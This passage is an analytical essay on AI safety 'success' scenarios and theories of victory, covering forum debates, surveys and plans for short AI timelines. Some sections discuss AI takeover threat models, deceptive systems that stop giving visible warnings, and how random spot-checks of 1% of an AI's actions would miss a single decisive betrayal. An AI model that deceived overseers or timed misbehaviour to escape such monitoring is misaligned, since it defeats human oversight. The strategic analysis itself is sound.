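The rules fixed the ending, so the number of happy endings is no evidence that the future will be good. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

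new odds = old odds × P(happy entry | good future) / P(happy entry | bad future)

The contest required every entry to end well, so the probability of a happy ending was 1 whether the real future turns out good or bad. Reading the entries therefore does not change the odds of a good future. Someone who gave humanity a 10% chance of one before reading all 144 entries should still give it 10% afterwards.

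The entries are better evidence of what entrants thought a good outcome would require. All three top entries put the most advanced AI under some form of international control. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), another entry, also relied on a global safety project. But the rules encouraged entries to agree on this, because they excluded worlds in which one great power had beaten the others and included a question for every entrant about how the world had avoided an arms race. People who thought no good outcome was possible under the rules also had little reason to enter.

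Even a sound list of requirements would not show which measures help. If governments adopt prediction markets in half of all good futures and in half of all bad ones, the markets make no difference. Readers cannot learn this from a contest limited to good futures. A second contest, with the same rules up to 2040 but a catastrophe at the end, would at least have given them bad futures to compare with the good ones.

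The winners' comments outside their entries are better evidence of how likely such futures are, because no rule required them to be pessimistic there. Yass expected misalignment by default, Wagner did not think the real world would be as lucky as his invented one, and Vassar thought his own story was contrived. But they were only three of 352 contestants, and their opinions were not independent, because all three had ties to the community that worries most about AI.

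The institute warned in its launch post that vivid pictures of disaster can make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome rather than its probability. A vivid picture of success could have the same effect. Wagner warned readers not to treat his story, or any other entry, as a reason to think that alignment would work itself out. Forum readers could see that warning next to the story, but the institute also wanted to reach people who had never visited the forum. In the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) announced a follow-up contest with a Hollywood organisation for the pilot of a television series set in a desirable and achievable future.

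## What the scenarios assume in common, and whether their number is a reason for hope

The happy endings of the six scenarios in "What success looks like", like those of the contest entries, are not evidence about the future. But the number of routes might still give a reader hope, since only one has to work. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how different the routes are.

Hobbhahn and colleagues list takeoff speed and the number of developers among their variables but do not set them for each scenario, so some entries in this table are inferences from the stories. (Wei Dai had drawn up a similar table for five other scenarios in *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019).)

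| Scenario | Alignment | Takeoff | Developers | Who acts | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | Easy | Almost any speed | Any number | Engineers | A simple method that nearly always works |
| Layered safeguards | Hard | Slow, over about ten years | Several companies | Companies and regulators | Nothing; safeguards have to stay ahead |
| Accident and regulation | Hard | Slow enough for a survivable accident | Many companies | Governments, urged on by safety advocates | Better methods, found during a forced delay |
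| Alignment by chance | Unsolved, but the first system happens to be safe | Slow enough to align later systems in time | One at first, then many | The first system's operators | Methods developed with the first system's help |
| US-China cooperation | Hard | Postponed by agreement | A few joint projects | The great powers | Robustly aligned systems from those projects |
| Apollo project | Hard | Slow enough for a lead to last | One state far ahead | That state's government | Rivals stop, and the leader has time for safety work |

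The last column varies less than the others. In five of the six scenarios, somebody eventually has to find an alignment method that works on very powerful systems. Governments in the accident, US-China and Apollo scenarios mainly provide time to look for it. Only the layered-safeguards scenario can do without one, but the danger in that scenario never ends.

### Time to correct mistakes

All six scenarios assume that people can notice a failure and correct it before it does permanent damage. Layered safeguards depends on this most, because its companies learn from each model that wrongly passes a test. The accident scenario needs a crash that the world survives. In the easy alignment scenario, engineers still have to understand the exceptions and intervene. US-China cooperation and the Apollo project try to allow time for correction by holding back development. In alignment by chance, the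 first system needs no correction, but its operators have to spread their methods before somebody else builds an unaligned one.

The outcome depends on whether people can repair a failure before it becomes irreversible. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face eight days after the attack ended. That was soon enough because people could still contain the systems involved, but it would be far too late for a system able to copy itself to thousands of computers in an afternoon.

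### Warnings that people believe

The accident and US-China scenarios depend entirely on governments seeing a warning and acting on it. The layered safeguards scenario depends on companies responding to their own alarms, and the Apollo project scenario depends on rivals believing the leader has a head start. The easy alignment and alignment by chance scenarios hardly depend on warnings.

A deceptive system produces visible warnings only while it is bad at deceiving, so there may be less evidence as the danger grows. People may also ignore the evidence they have. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and posts as So8res, thought they would. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he called it wishful thinking to expect an AI accident to make people take the danger seriously, since the world had just had a warning about pandemics from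 covid and had responded poorly. He complained that the American government had banned private covid tests, told citizens not to use protective equipment and confiscated equipment that states had bought.

The same government also helped pay for vaccines that were in use within a year, so its record on covid is mixed. The response to the AI incidents of 2026 was also mixed. OpenAI paused training, but the White House settled for a voluntary accord. A scenario that needs one good decision after a warning is therefore more plausible than one that needs a long series of them.

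### Somebody willing to pay

In the easy alignment scenario, alignment by chance keeps the alignment tax so small that most developers accept it voluntarily. In the others, somebody has to accept a noticeable tax or make others accept it. Governments push companies to do so in the layered safeguards and accident scenarios. In US-China cooperation, the great powers make significant sacrifices, and in the Apollo project, the leading state gives up part of its lead to improve safety. Goodwill at the leading AI company therefore matters less in these scenarios than an authority that can compel the others. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge also suggests this, because the company justified the decision by what careless competitors would do.

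One of the proposed catalysts would reduce the cost of restraint. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that many states could own a fund with large holdings in the main AI companies, so that all of them would profit if TAI went well. Governments could also compensate companies that abandon risky projects, much as some have paid people to hand in their guns. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the fund could backfire, because governments with a financial stake in AI might resist costly safety rules. Compensation could also backfire, because a company might start a risky project to be paid to stop.

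### Systems that stay aligned

Two weeks after "What success looks like" appeared, Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, argued against an assumption behind nearly every plan, that the properties that make a system safe will survive a sharp left turn, or jump in capability. He expected the jump to break many of those properties, while *Possible miracles* includes the hope that it will be small. He went through a range of research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem.

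This objection applies most strongly to the alignment by chance scenario, because its operators use one aligned system to align stronger ones. The easy alignment scenario assumes that better models understand people better and stay harmless. The layered safeguards scenario allows for failures in single models, but a jump in capability could defeat several safeguards at once. The three government-led scenarios postpone the jump, so more research is done before it happens.

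In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. But he said he was pessimistic in large part because almost nobody worked on the parts of the problem he considered central, not because the problem was extraordinarily difficult technically. If he was right, more researchers on those parts would improve the odds in all six scenarios, so his argument supports optimism more than its tone suggests.

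### What counts as success

The scenarios also count any future as a success if humanity survives and keeps control, which includes some terrible futures. A commenter on "What success looks like" described a "median-optimistic" scenario in which alignment is somewhat easier than expected and the boundary between people and AI dissolves, but wars along the way kill millions or tens of millions of people. This could be a success by the usual definition, though if people and machines merged, it might be hard to say whether humanity was still in control.

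In a comment on Soares's post, the forum user titotal made the related point that an unaligned AI may do things people do not want without causing human extinction. Many outcomes lie between extinction and the future of leisure and medical breakthroughs in the six scenarios. If humanity has a 40% chance of avoiding takeover, and people would welcome half of the resulting futures, then the chance of a welcome future is 20%. Someone who hears "a 40% chance of success" and imagines the pleasant version would overestimate its likelihood by a factor of two.

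### As stable as nuclear weapons

A commenter asked Hobbhahn and colleagues how long the success in their stories would last. The commenter found a stable success harder to imagine than a stable failure, since human extinction would probably be permanent. One aligned AGI might prevent anyone from building an unaligned one, but it would then have a worrying amount of power. Perhaps nobody would want an unaligned system once alignment was solved. But with many developers and a slow takeoff, one company's success would not automatically extend to the rest of the world. People might also wrongly believe that their system was aligned.

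One author agreed that the question was very important and deserved its own post. The author expected that most actors would follow rules and that organisations would try to prevent the technology from spreading, but thought a small disturbance could still make the whole system collapse. No realistic scenario felt more stable to the author than the situation with nuclear weapons, a comparison the author called "not very reassuring". A really stable outcome would require either governance strict enough to keep all but one actor from reaching AGI, or enough trust for rivals to build the same AGI together. These are demanding versions of the Apollo and US-China scenarios.

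The record of nuclear weapons is hard to use as a benchmark. No nuclear war has broken out in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 46%, and even at 3% a year it would be about 10%. We therefore can't tell from the peace so far whether the arrangement has been fairly safe or just lucky.

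The measure of success also changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) judged the danger of nuclear war to be much greater than in the late 1980s, even though Russia and the United States had made deep cuts to their arsenals since then. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Foreign Policy that he did not expect the end of the last treaty limiting those arsenals to bring dramatic changes in the near future, but no other treaty caps them.

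AI could easily be less stable than nuclear weapons. Only nine states have warheads, thieves cannot copy them over the internet, and they cannot make plans. But aligned AI might help people find and stop dangerous systems, while more warheads do little to protect anyone from the existing ones. Another commenter was content to leave the longer term until people got there, but the author wanted to reduce the risk as much as possible beforehand.

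### The missing pivotal act

One of the authors explained why the post left out pivotal acts. A reader accepted that the authors might not want to discuss plans that sound frightening, but argued that a pivotal act did not have to be frightening. The reader called it "tragic" that people so rarely discussed other kinds of pivotal act, more gradual pivotal processes, or simply things that would be very good.

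According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2015 article on Arbital defined pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term spread only after 2020, and most people picked it up from context. The definition requires a lasting effect but doesn't mention force, secrecy or AI. A treaty that permanently ended the danger would seem to qualify, though a six-week pause would not.

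A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* rejected the whole approach, arguing that people mostly do not make complex systems safer through single heroic changes. The commenter said the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, and challenged readers to name pivotal acts from the past. This is good evidence that such acts are rare, but it does not rebut Yudkowsky's view that one is necessary. If he is right, their rarity is a reason for pessimism and not for choosing another plan.

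Leaving out pivotal acts also did not remove the problem they are supposed to solve. If many groups can build AGI and one careless group could destroy the world, somebody has to stop the technology from spreading. "What success looks like" gives this job to governments. The alignment by chance and Apollo project scenarios could both involve force if persuasion failed. To judge the remaining scenarios, readers need to know how much force is acceptable and who may use it, which a frank discussion of pivotal acts would have had to cover.

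### Helpers under human direction

The six scenarios also take for granted what kind of thing AI will be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined this assumption in "Four visions of Transformative AI success" (2024). He sorted the futures that people in the field work towards into four types, which he called caricatures. In the first, helper AIs do what particular people want. In the second, autonomous AIs do what they think best. The third relies on enhanced human brains, and in the fourth nobody builds transformative AI, either temporarily or permanently.

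Nearly everything in "What success looks like" fits the vision of helper AIs. In the alignment-by-chance scenario, the system is safe because it works out what its operators intend. The accident and US-China scenarios add a period without TAI, but only to prepare for aligned systems later. Byrnes would welcome such a delay, though he pointed out that people who gain six years still need another plan for using them. None of the six scenarios uses enhanced human brains. The "human values" in the US-China scenario are too vague to show whether its AI would wait for instructions.

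Byrnes doubted that AIs would remain helpers. People who let their AIs make fast decisions without asking would gain an advantage over people who supervised theirs closely, so competition could quickly reduce supervision to almost nothing. He also thought that people fool themselves about this. They say an AI will be safe because somebody will watch it very closely, then later say it will be extremely powerful because it thinks much faster than anyone could watch, though it may not be possible to have both.

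The replies disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter thought helper AIs might work on their own for the equivalent of many months. To speed up research thirtyfold, a project can spend at most a thirtieth of its original time on steps only people can do, so AI has to take over about 97% of the work. But people could still switch off the servers, monitor everything that went in and out, and retrain a system that misbehaved. Checking a random 1% of its actions would be enough against some dangers. It would give people a 95% chance of catching a system that misbehaved 300 times, but only a 1% chance of catching a single decisive betrayal.

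Another commenter saw no real advantage in full autonomy. Someone could tell an AI to plan a cure for cancer, check the plan, and then let the AI carry it out. A few approvals at important moments would take little time. This argument is convincing for medical research, where the experiments take months anyway, but less so for cyberattacks or war, where an opponent may act while somebody is still reading the plan.

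Byrnes replied that he cared less about how long an AI works alone than about what it is trying to do. An AI that rents a laboratory and invents a better solar cell can act very independently and still be a helper, because its goal is clear. Many political and ethical questions have no such clear goal. People may want something that they would reject after more thought, and their conclusion may depend on who guides the thinking. Someone who is wrong about an important matter and doesn't want to find out can ignore a helper's advice or switch to a more flattering helper. The six scenarios need governments and companies to make wise decisions, and helper AIs would not provide that wisdom to people who did not ask for it.

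Byrnes did not like the idea of autonomous AIs either, but he expected them to arrive, perhaps with only years of notice, and urged people to prepare for them. If he was right, all six scenarios lack a plan for one of the more likely futures.

### Six routes

The hopeful way to read the scenarios is as a set of alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six has a 10% chance of working and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one works is then

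1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or almost even odds, although no single scenario is likely. If the scenarios excluded one another, as easy alignment excludes those in which alignment is hard, their chances would add up to as much as 60%.

Now suppose that all six need the same thing, such as an alignment method that still works on much stronger systems, and that there is a 30% chance of getting it. For each scenario to keep its overall chance of 10%, it has to work a third of the time when the shared condition is met. The chance that at least one works falls to

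0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁶) ≈ 0.27

The chance that at least one scenario works can't exceed the chance that the shared condition is met, which is 30% here. Adding six more scenarios of the same kind would raise the total from 47% to 72% if they were independent, but only from 27% to just under 30% if they shared the condition. Raising the chance of meeting the condition would help much more. If that chance doubled to 60%, and each scenario still worked a third of the time when the condition was met, the total would reach 55%.

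The number of scenarios also depends on how they are divided. Splitting US-China cooperation into a treaty after an accident and a treaty after a scientific report would make seven routes without improving the odds of success. The same goes for failures. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and considers which scenarios could have led there. A long list of such scenarios would be useful for prevention, but its length would not make failure more likely.

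### Sixteen requirements

Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within the lifetimes of people now living at more than 90%. Readers had told him that catastrophe seemed a small target and that they did not understand why he was confident humanity would hit it. He replied that survival was the small target. He saw success as a set of requirements, and he called ruin disjunctive because it happens if any one of them fails. In that case success is conjunctive, meaning that all of them must be met.

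He grouped them under three headings and did not claim that the list was complete:

- The state of the world: there is a way to use an early AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, a leading organisation knows and accepts it, that organisation has enough time, and no government gets in the way.
- Technical alignment: researchers influence how developers build AGI, see every lethal problem early enough, make real progress, and do much of the work without an AGI to study.
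- The organisation itself: its staff care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice danger signs, and neither split into rival groups nor leak the technology.

Even a short chain of requirements has poor odds, like the six steps of the accident scenario. A route with five steps, each 80% likely, succeeds only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The full version of the list above has 16 main items. If they are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance of meeting all of them is about 3%. At 95% each it is 44%, so the result depends heavily on small differences that nobody can measure.

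Soares knew that multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look impossible. The steps are not independent, because a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity is competent and manages each step 95% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is less competent and manages each step 75% of the time. The average chance per step is still 80%, but the chance of getting through all 16 steps rises from 3% to 12%. Almost all of that 12% comes from the possibility that humanity is competent. Soares accepted this reasoning and wrote that no list, however long, could push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, though he thought that chance was small.

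Correlation therefore makes a long chain of requirements more likely to be met in full, but it also makes the alternatives more likely to fail together, so having many of them is less reassuring. Anyone who defends a long chain by arguing that general competence would help meet all its requirements also has to admit that, without that competence, several of the alternatives would fail together.

### A premise that the list leaves out

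The best criticism of the list came from titotal, who noticed that Soares took it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but never stated this as a premise. A great deal depends on it. If people can survive a failed attempt and try again, the chance of eventual success is

s / (1 − (1 − s) × r)

where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and r is the chance that people survive a failure. If s is 20% and no failure is survivable, humanity succeeds 20% of the time. If half of all failures are survivable, this rises to 33%, and if 90% are, to 71%. The formula assumes that people learn nothing between attempts, so the real improvement could be greater.

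Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is not very good. He said that evolution never selected people for science, and that the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about three days of playing against itself. He conceded that this did not prove anything about physical science. The concession matters because a Go program can practice on millions of perfectly simulated games, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would have to act in a world it could not simulate, where people might notice its mistakes.

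MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends the missing premise by listing advantages that an AGI skilled in science and engineering could have over people, such as speed or mathematical ability. Each might be enough for it to outperform them quickly. This is the six-routes argument with the AI in place of humanity, and it has the same weakness. If all the advantages depend on better thinking soon turning into physical power, listing many of them adds little support for the premise.

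Another commenter, RAB, objected that Soares had ignored several ways out: an accident followed by a huge effort, a slow takeoff, and AGI that is further away than MIRI expected. Soares had already mentioned some exceptions. His model assumed a real alignment problem and some time pressure, so it doesn't cover cases where alignment is easy, and a lasting treaty between the United States and China would relieve much of the time pressure. He also noted that very good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination.

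Soares's list looks most like a complete set of requirements if one organisation has to build an aligned AGI and use it to save the world. For instance, its staff need to keep the technology secret because they would lose their lead if it leaked. In the layered safeguards scenario, several companies already have powerful systems and none of them needs such a lead, though the scenario has other demanding requirements. Soares was therefore partly describing what one scenario requires, although he would probably answer that the others are just as demanding.

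### What would decide it

One model can include both calculations. Each scenario is a chain of steps, the scenarios are alternatives, and some steps appear in all of them. People who disagree about the odds mostly disagree about how many steps are shared and how likely those steps are to work. Karnofsky, who by default gives luck a large role, expects few steps to be indispensable.

Evidence can bear on some of this. One question is whether people will keep surviving and repairing failures as systems become more capable. Each failure they survive and repair, including the attack on Hugging Face, makes second chances look slightly more realistic, but only for systems about as capable as the one that failed. Another question is whether alignment methods developed on a weak model keep working, unchanged, on a much stronger one. If they regularly do, the step that Soares considered neglected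 is less of an obstacle. If they fail abruptly at some level of capability, nearly all the scenarios become less likely together.

It also matters whether the scenarios fail separately, and on this point the events of 2026 favour Soares. President Trump's refusal to slow AI down left layered safeguards without an authority that could bind every company. It also blocked the strict rules of the accident scenario and made a US-China agreement to hold back much less likely. One government's policy therefore weakened three of the six scenarios at once, though a different president could revive all three just as quickly.

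## How the community received the scenarios and what it wrote next

Most commenters on *What success looks like* were pleased that somebody had written it. One called it "neglected work". Another, who had been planning a post with the same title, wanted more research on what a good outcome could look like and which measures would make it more likely. Someone who had summarised entries to the worldbuilding contest recommended them as a similar project with less focus on alignment. Much of the criticism was about omissions, such as the politics of controlling an aligned system and how long success would last.

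On 2 February 2026 the post had 20 comments and 116 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, the seventh highest score among the 20 posts listed there for Marius Hobbhahn (user name mariushobbhahn). The median was about 76 points. His beginner's guide to AI safety had 128, and his report on talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety had 138.

The post did much worse on LessWrong, where Hobbhahn and colleagues linked to it the day it appeared. In June 2026 the link had 19 points and few comments. In November 2025 LessWrong's topic page on success models showed 128 points for Wei Dai's comparison of five success stories, 112 for Steven Byrnes's four visions and 85 for Karnofsky's "Success without dignity".

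Scores like these are poor evidence of quality or influence. On both sites, experienced users' votes can count for more than one point, so 116 points may come from far fewer than 116 people. Readers who followed the link from LessWrong could vote on the other forum instead, and Dai, Byrnes and Karnofsky all had established audiences. At most, the gap suggests few people on LessWrong noticed the post.

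In October 2022, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had done further work on success stories since Dai's. The user had found many frameworks for comparing technical proposals, but hardly anything on the political and social paths by which humanity might survive. "What success looks like" had covered this on the same site four months earlier, but the user didn't mention it. The user wanted a framework because people's proposals can contradict their own expectations. For example, someone who plans to persuade AI companies to cooperate can't consistently be certain that cooperative regulation will never happen. The question had eight points and six comments in November 2025.

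### A survey of plans

Max Räuker, who co-wrote "What success looks like" with four others, helped run a much larger inquiry, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent the survey to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. The organisers chose people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future.

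The organisers asked each person for a theory of victory, meaning the main high-level plan they would propose for how humanity could manage TAI and get good outcomes that last. A success scenario can rely on a well-timed accident, but someone proposing a plan has to explain what people should do if that accident doesn't happen.

Respondents also rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. The organisers' example from global health was a better or cheaper malaria vaccine. The 24 catalysts in "What success looks like" are about as specific. The survey also covered goals missing from the list, the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and the arrival date of TAI. Researchers could therefore check whether people who expect TAI soon want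 to fund different things from people who expect it late.

Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results on request and expects recipients to follow its rules on sharing the information, so the ratings and proposed plans are not public. Räuker and a colleague, Aird, also sorted theories of victory into five categories. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, publicly reports that these largely overlap with the six scenarios. This is only weak confirmation that the six cover the main possibilities, because Räuker worked on both lists.

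Even with full access, readers would have to treat the results carefully. In choosing whom to ask, the organisers favoured people who already took existential risk seriously, and more than half of those asked did not respond. If, hypothetically, 70% of the 107 respondents supported some goal, support among all 229 people asked could be anywhere between 33% and 86%, depending on what the other 122 thought.

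The survey's timing was also unlucky, because it came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and governments soon became far more interested in AI. One of the organisers later regretted the timing because the survey didn't cover policies that had since become possible, but still considered the report a good second course in AI strategy. Two training programmes put the report on their reading lists.

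### Criteria for a theory of victory

Convergence Analysis developed the idea further in 2024. It argued that nobody could predict AI well enough to plan for a single future. In one tournament on existential risk, experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed about AI after months of debate. Convergence Analysis therefore recommended testing strategies against many combinations of variables, such as timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

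The number of combinations grows quickly with each added variable. Two variables with three values each give nine combinations, and one set of 14 variables from the research literature gives more than 15 million. The ten variables in "What success looks like" would give 59,049 if each had three values. Nobody can write a story for every combination, so a planner needs a way to judge strategies that doesn't depend on having the right story.

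In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Convergence Analysis splits a theory of victory into an endgame, which is the secure state people want to reach, and a strategy for reaching it. The reasoning comes partly from chess. Beginners often find it easier to learn one standard arrangement of their pieces than to learn how to avoid each opening trap, and aiming at one good outcome may likewise be easier than dodging every bad one. There are five criteria:

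- Security: the endgame keeps existential risk from AI negligible for a very long time. The expected time to failure should be several hundreds or thousands of years.
- Optionality: humanity can still change its mind about its long-term relationship with AI, and has not locked in a dystopian or mediocre future.
- Plausibility: the strategy could really happen. A plan to persuade every major AI company to stop at once, voluntarily, does not qualify.
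- Prescriptiveness: the strategy tells people what to do. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not.
- Robustness: the theory meets the other criteria in all plausible circumstances, probably by prescribing different strategies for different cases.

The figure given for security is looser than the word "negligible". If the yearly risk is constant and the expected time to failure is 300 years, the chance of failure within a century is

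1 − (1 − 1/300)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28

Even if the expected time until a catastrophe is 1,000 years, the chance of one within a century is still almost 10%. The group's earlier post set a better standard, that the risk should keep falling from year to year. The group thinks nuclear deterrence fails this standard because it depends on nuclear powers behaving rationally. "What success looks like" describes six scenarios, but one of its authors could not think of a realistic scenario more stable than the nuclear one, so by this standard none of the six may end in victory.

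Robustness, by contrast, may be impossible to achieve if taken literally. A theory that works in all plausible circumstances would have to work even if TAI is two years away and alignment is extremely hard, and perhaps no theory would. A theory that works in most plausible circumstances would still be useful.

Convergence Analysis applied the criteria to three candidates and did not choose between them. The first is a moratorium, which would halt AI development above some threshold. The second is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops everyone else from building TAI. The third is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technology, for example in cybersecurity and medicine, fast enough to stay ahead of harmful uses.

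| Candidate | Endgame | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Secure while it holds, and people can lift it later | Clear, but it needs unprecedented global coordination and control of computing power |
| AI leviathan | Could enforce security for good, but mistakes in its design might be permanent | Possible if people can control the system; leaves open who should build it and whose interests it serves |
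| Defensive acceleration | Secure if defence stays ahead; rules out no technology forever | Governments can pay for defence, but companies follow profit, and nobody can always tell in advance which technologies are defensive |

A moratorium resembles the US-China scenario, and the first country to build TAI could create a leviathan much as the leader in the Apollo scenario imposes its terms. None of the six scenarios is built around defensive acceleration, though one of the 2022 catalysts, differential technological development, is a predecessor of it.

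The five criteria don't measure the harm a strategy might do on the way to its endgame. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to insist on disarmament elsewhere. He accepted that this might take one or two wars, which he expected to be brief. His plan was prescriptive, and its endgame was an international authority with sole control of the bomb. Albert Einstein objected that even a victory over the Soviet Union would leave Western Europe in ruins. This is a strong objection, but the criteria don't take it into account.

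### Layered safeguards as a theory of victory

The layered safeguards scenario is a useful test of the criteria because it easily meets some and fails others. In its endgame, many checks keep ahead of many AI systems. It does well on optionality because several companies share the technology, off switches still work, and nobody has made a permanent choice for everyone else.

The scenario passes the security test only because it assumes that safeguards improve faster than the systems. A theory of victory would have to explain why they should. One possible explanation is that each generation of trusted AI helps build the checks for the next, but then the plan depends on the AI that builds the checks being trustworthy.

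The scenario is strongest on prescriptiveness. Hobbhahn and colleagues match ten catalysts to it, more than to any other, and most are things that specific people or institutions can start doing, such as a company hiring a red team or a legislature protecting whistleblowers. Alignment by chance seems much less prescriptive. Its catalysts are treaties, laws and differential technological development. These may help spread a safe method once the first system has turned out well, but two of the three do nothing to make that system safe.

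On plausibility, the weak point in late 2026 was still the lack of an authority that could bind every company.

The scenario is not robust as written, because it does not cover a fast takeoff. The natural fix is a conditional rule, such as "rely on safeguards while progress is gradual, and stop training if capability rises faster than a set rate". But somebody must have the power to stop the training, even at companies that want to continue, so the fix makes the scenario more robust but less plausible. A planner could accept this trade-off, but the problem does not come up in the original story.

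### Three dangers instead of one

Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues wrote *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that began as a team at Rethink Priorities. The report outlines nine visions, which differ in how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is and how the great powers relate to one another. The researchers rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They consider the dangers separately because a plan that prevents AI takeover may make other disasters more likely. They describe the ratings as subjective.

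This makes some of the 2022 scenarios look less attractive. An Apollo project could reduce the danger of AI takeover but increase the dangers of war and concentrated power. Easy alignment nearly removes the danger of takeover but makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention that a leader might misuse its advantage, but they don't compare the scenarios on this point.

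Delaney and colleagues also looked for policies that are worth pursuing whichever vision turns out best. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost every vision, but a bigger American lead over China seems less valuable in those that try to preserve a balance of power. The 2022 catalogue of catalysts already included information security, but its table does not match it to any of the six scenarios. If Delaney and colleagues are right, the table should have matched it to nearly all of them.

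They attribute much of the disagreement between visions to uncertainty about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and how much it will change the balance of power between states. Evidence could settle some of these questions, but people who agreed on all the facts could still choose different visions because they disagreed about how much risk of war is worth accepting to reduce the risk of takeover.

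Some of this work has become teaching material at BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety. By July 2026, *Unit 3* of one of its courses had a section called "Visions of Victory", which listed *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* among its resources and the Convergence post on theories of victory as optional reading.

### What Hobbhahn found missing

Hobbhahn announced in May 2023 that he had founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In January 2025 he returned to the question of how things could go well in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He was now worried that nobody had published a detailed plan for the case where an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He thought this case plausible enough that acting without a clear plan was becoming irresponsible.

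He imagined a company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan if it caused a delay of no more than three months, and he wanted to have the best possible answer ready. Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks in late 2026 could have fitted within that limit. He wanted AI companies to publish their own plans, without the secret parts, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them. He thought company safety frameworks were a good step but not detailed enough. He also suggested a prize for the best plan.

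Hobbhahn considered two achievements the bare minimum. The first powerful models must be secure against theft at level four or higher on a five-level scale, which roughly means they could withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not succeed at scheming, which means secretly working towards its own goals. Either it doesn't scheme at all, or people can detect its scheming or stop it from succeeding.

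In the outcome Hobbhahn had in mind, one or a few projects, almost certainly American, work under government and military protection. They keep their best models from the public and use them mostly for safety research, doing 100 years of human work in less than one year. They then use the results to make the next system safe. This is close to the central step of alignment by chance, but Hobbhahn relies on monitoring and control instead of luck.

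Hobbhahn deliberately made conservative assumptions. He assumed that alignment research produces no breakthroughs, that there are no major treaties or big new laws in the United States or Britain, and that nobody is willing to stop racing. These assumptions exclude the accident and US-China scenarios that he had helped to write. They are also the opposite of the comfortable assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against in "Death with Dignity". Hobbhahn lists some comfortable assumptions that remain: company leaders are trustworthy enough to use the first system for safety work, and neither war nor sabotage interrupts the project.

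A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* described it as a plan for a world where governments stay out and technical tools do everything. In the commenter's alternative, the American government would oversee AI development much more closely, restrain the race and improve security. The criticism is a little unfair, because soldiers and officials do protect the project in the outcome Hobbhahn describes. But they don't slow it down, and an effective government could slow the project as well as protect it.

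Hobbhahn criticized his own proposal, comparing it to adding brakes to a car without even considering seatbelts. He wanted a better version to state how much risk it would accept and to combine safeguards, with good evidence that they were uncorrelated. Combining such safeguards would address the problem of shared weaknesses, which the layered safeguards scenario leaves out. He also saw an inconsistency in wanting companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may refuse to pay that too.

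His timetable ends in a year. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model was still far from able to replace its research scientists. If his date proves too early, a plan for short timelines will still be useful, because the company in his example could make the same offer in 2030.

### Destinations without routes

*Positive visions for AI* (Rudolf and Florence, 2024) argued that the field's hopes for AI had become too modest as the technology got closer. Early discussions of AI safety had been about an intelligence explosion and colonising the universe. Since then, pessimists had focused on avoiding imminent extinction, people in policy had stopped mentioning radical benefits to avoid looking weird, and progress in machine learning had drawn researchers towards concrete experiments.

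Rudolf and Florence offered their own vision, in which AI agents take over everybody's paperwork, negotiate on people's behalf and give everyone advice and tutoring that few can now afford. Later, AI speeds up science, cures diseases and ends scarcity, and people spend their time on friendship, art and sport. Across 142 countries, life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person, which Rudolf and Florence take as a reason to want much more wealth.

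The correlation is good evidence that poor countries have a lot to gain, but weaker evidence about a world far richer than any country in the data. Their examples of life without scarcity have a similar limit. The Victorian upper class relied on servants, and Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, lasts about a week. Rudolf and Florence discuss the dangers of AI and acknowledge that politics and conflict might prevent a happy world even if the technology existed, but they explain the benefits in much more detail than how to overcome these obstacles.

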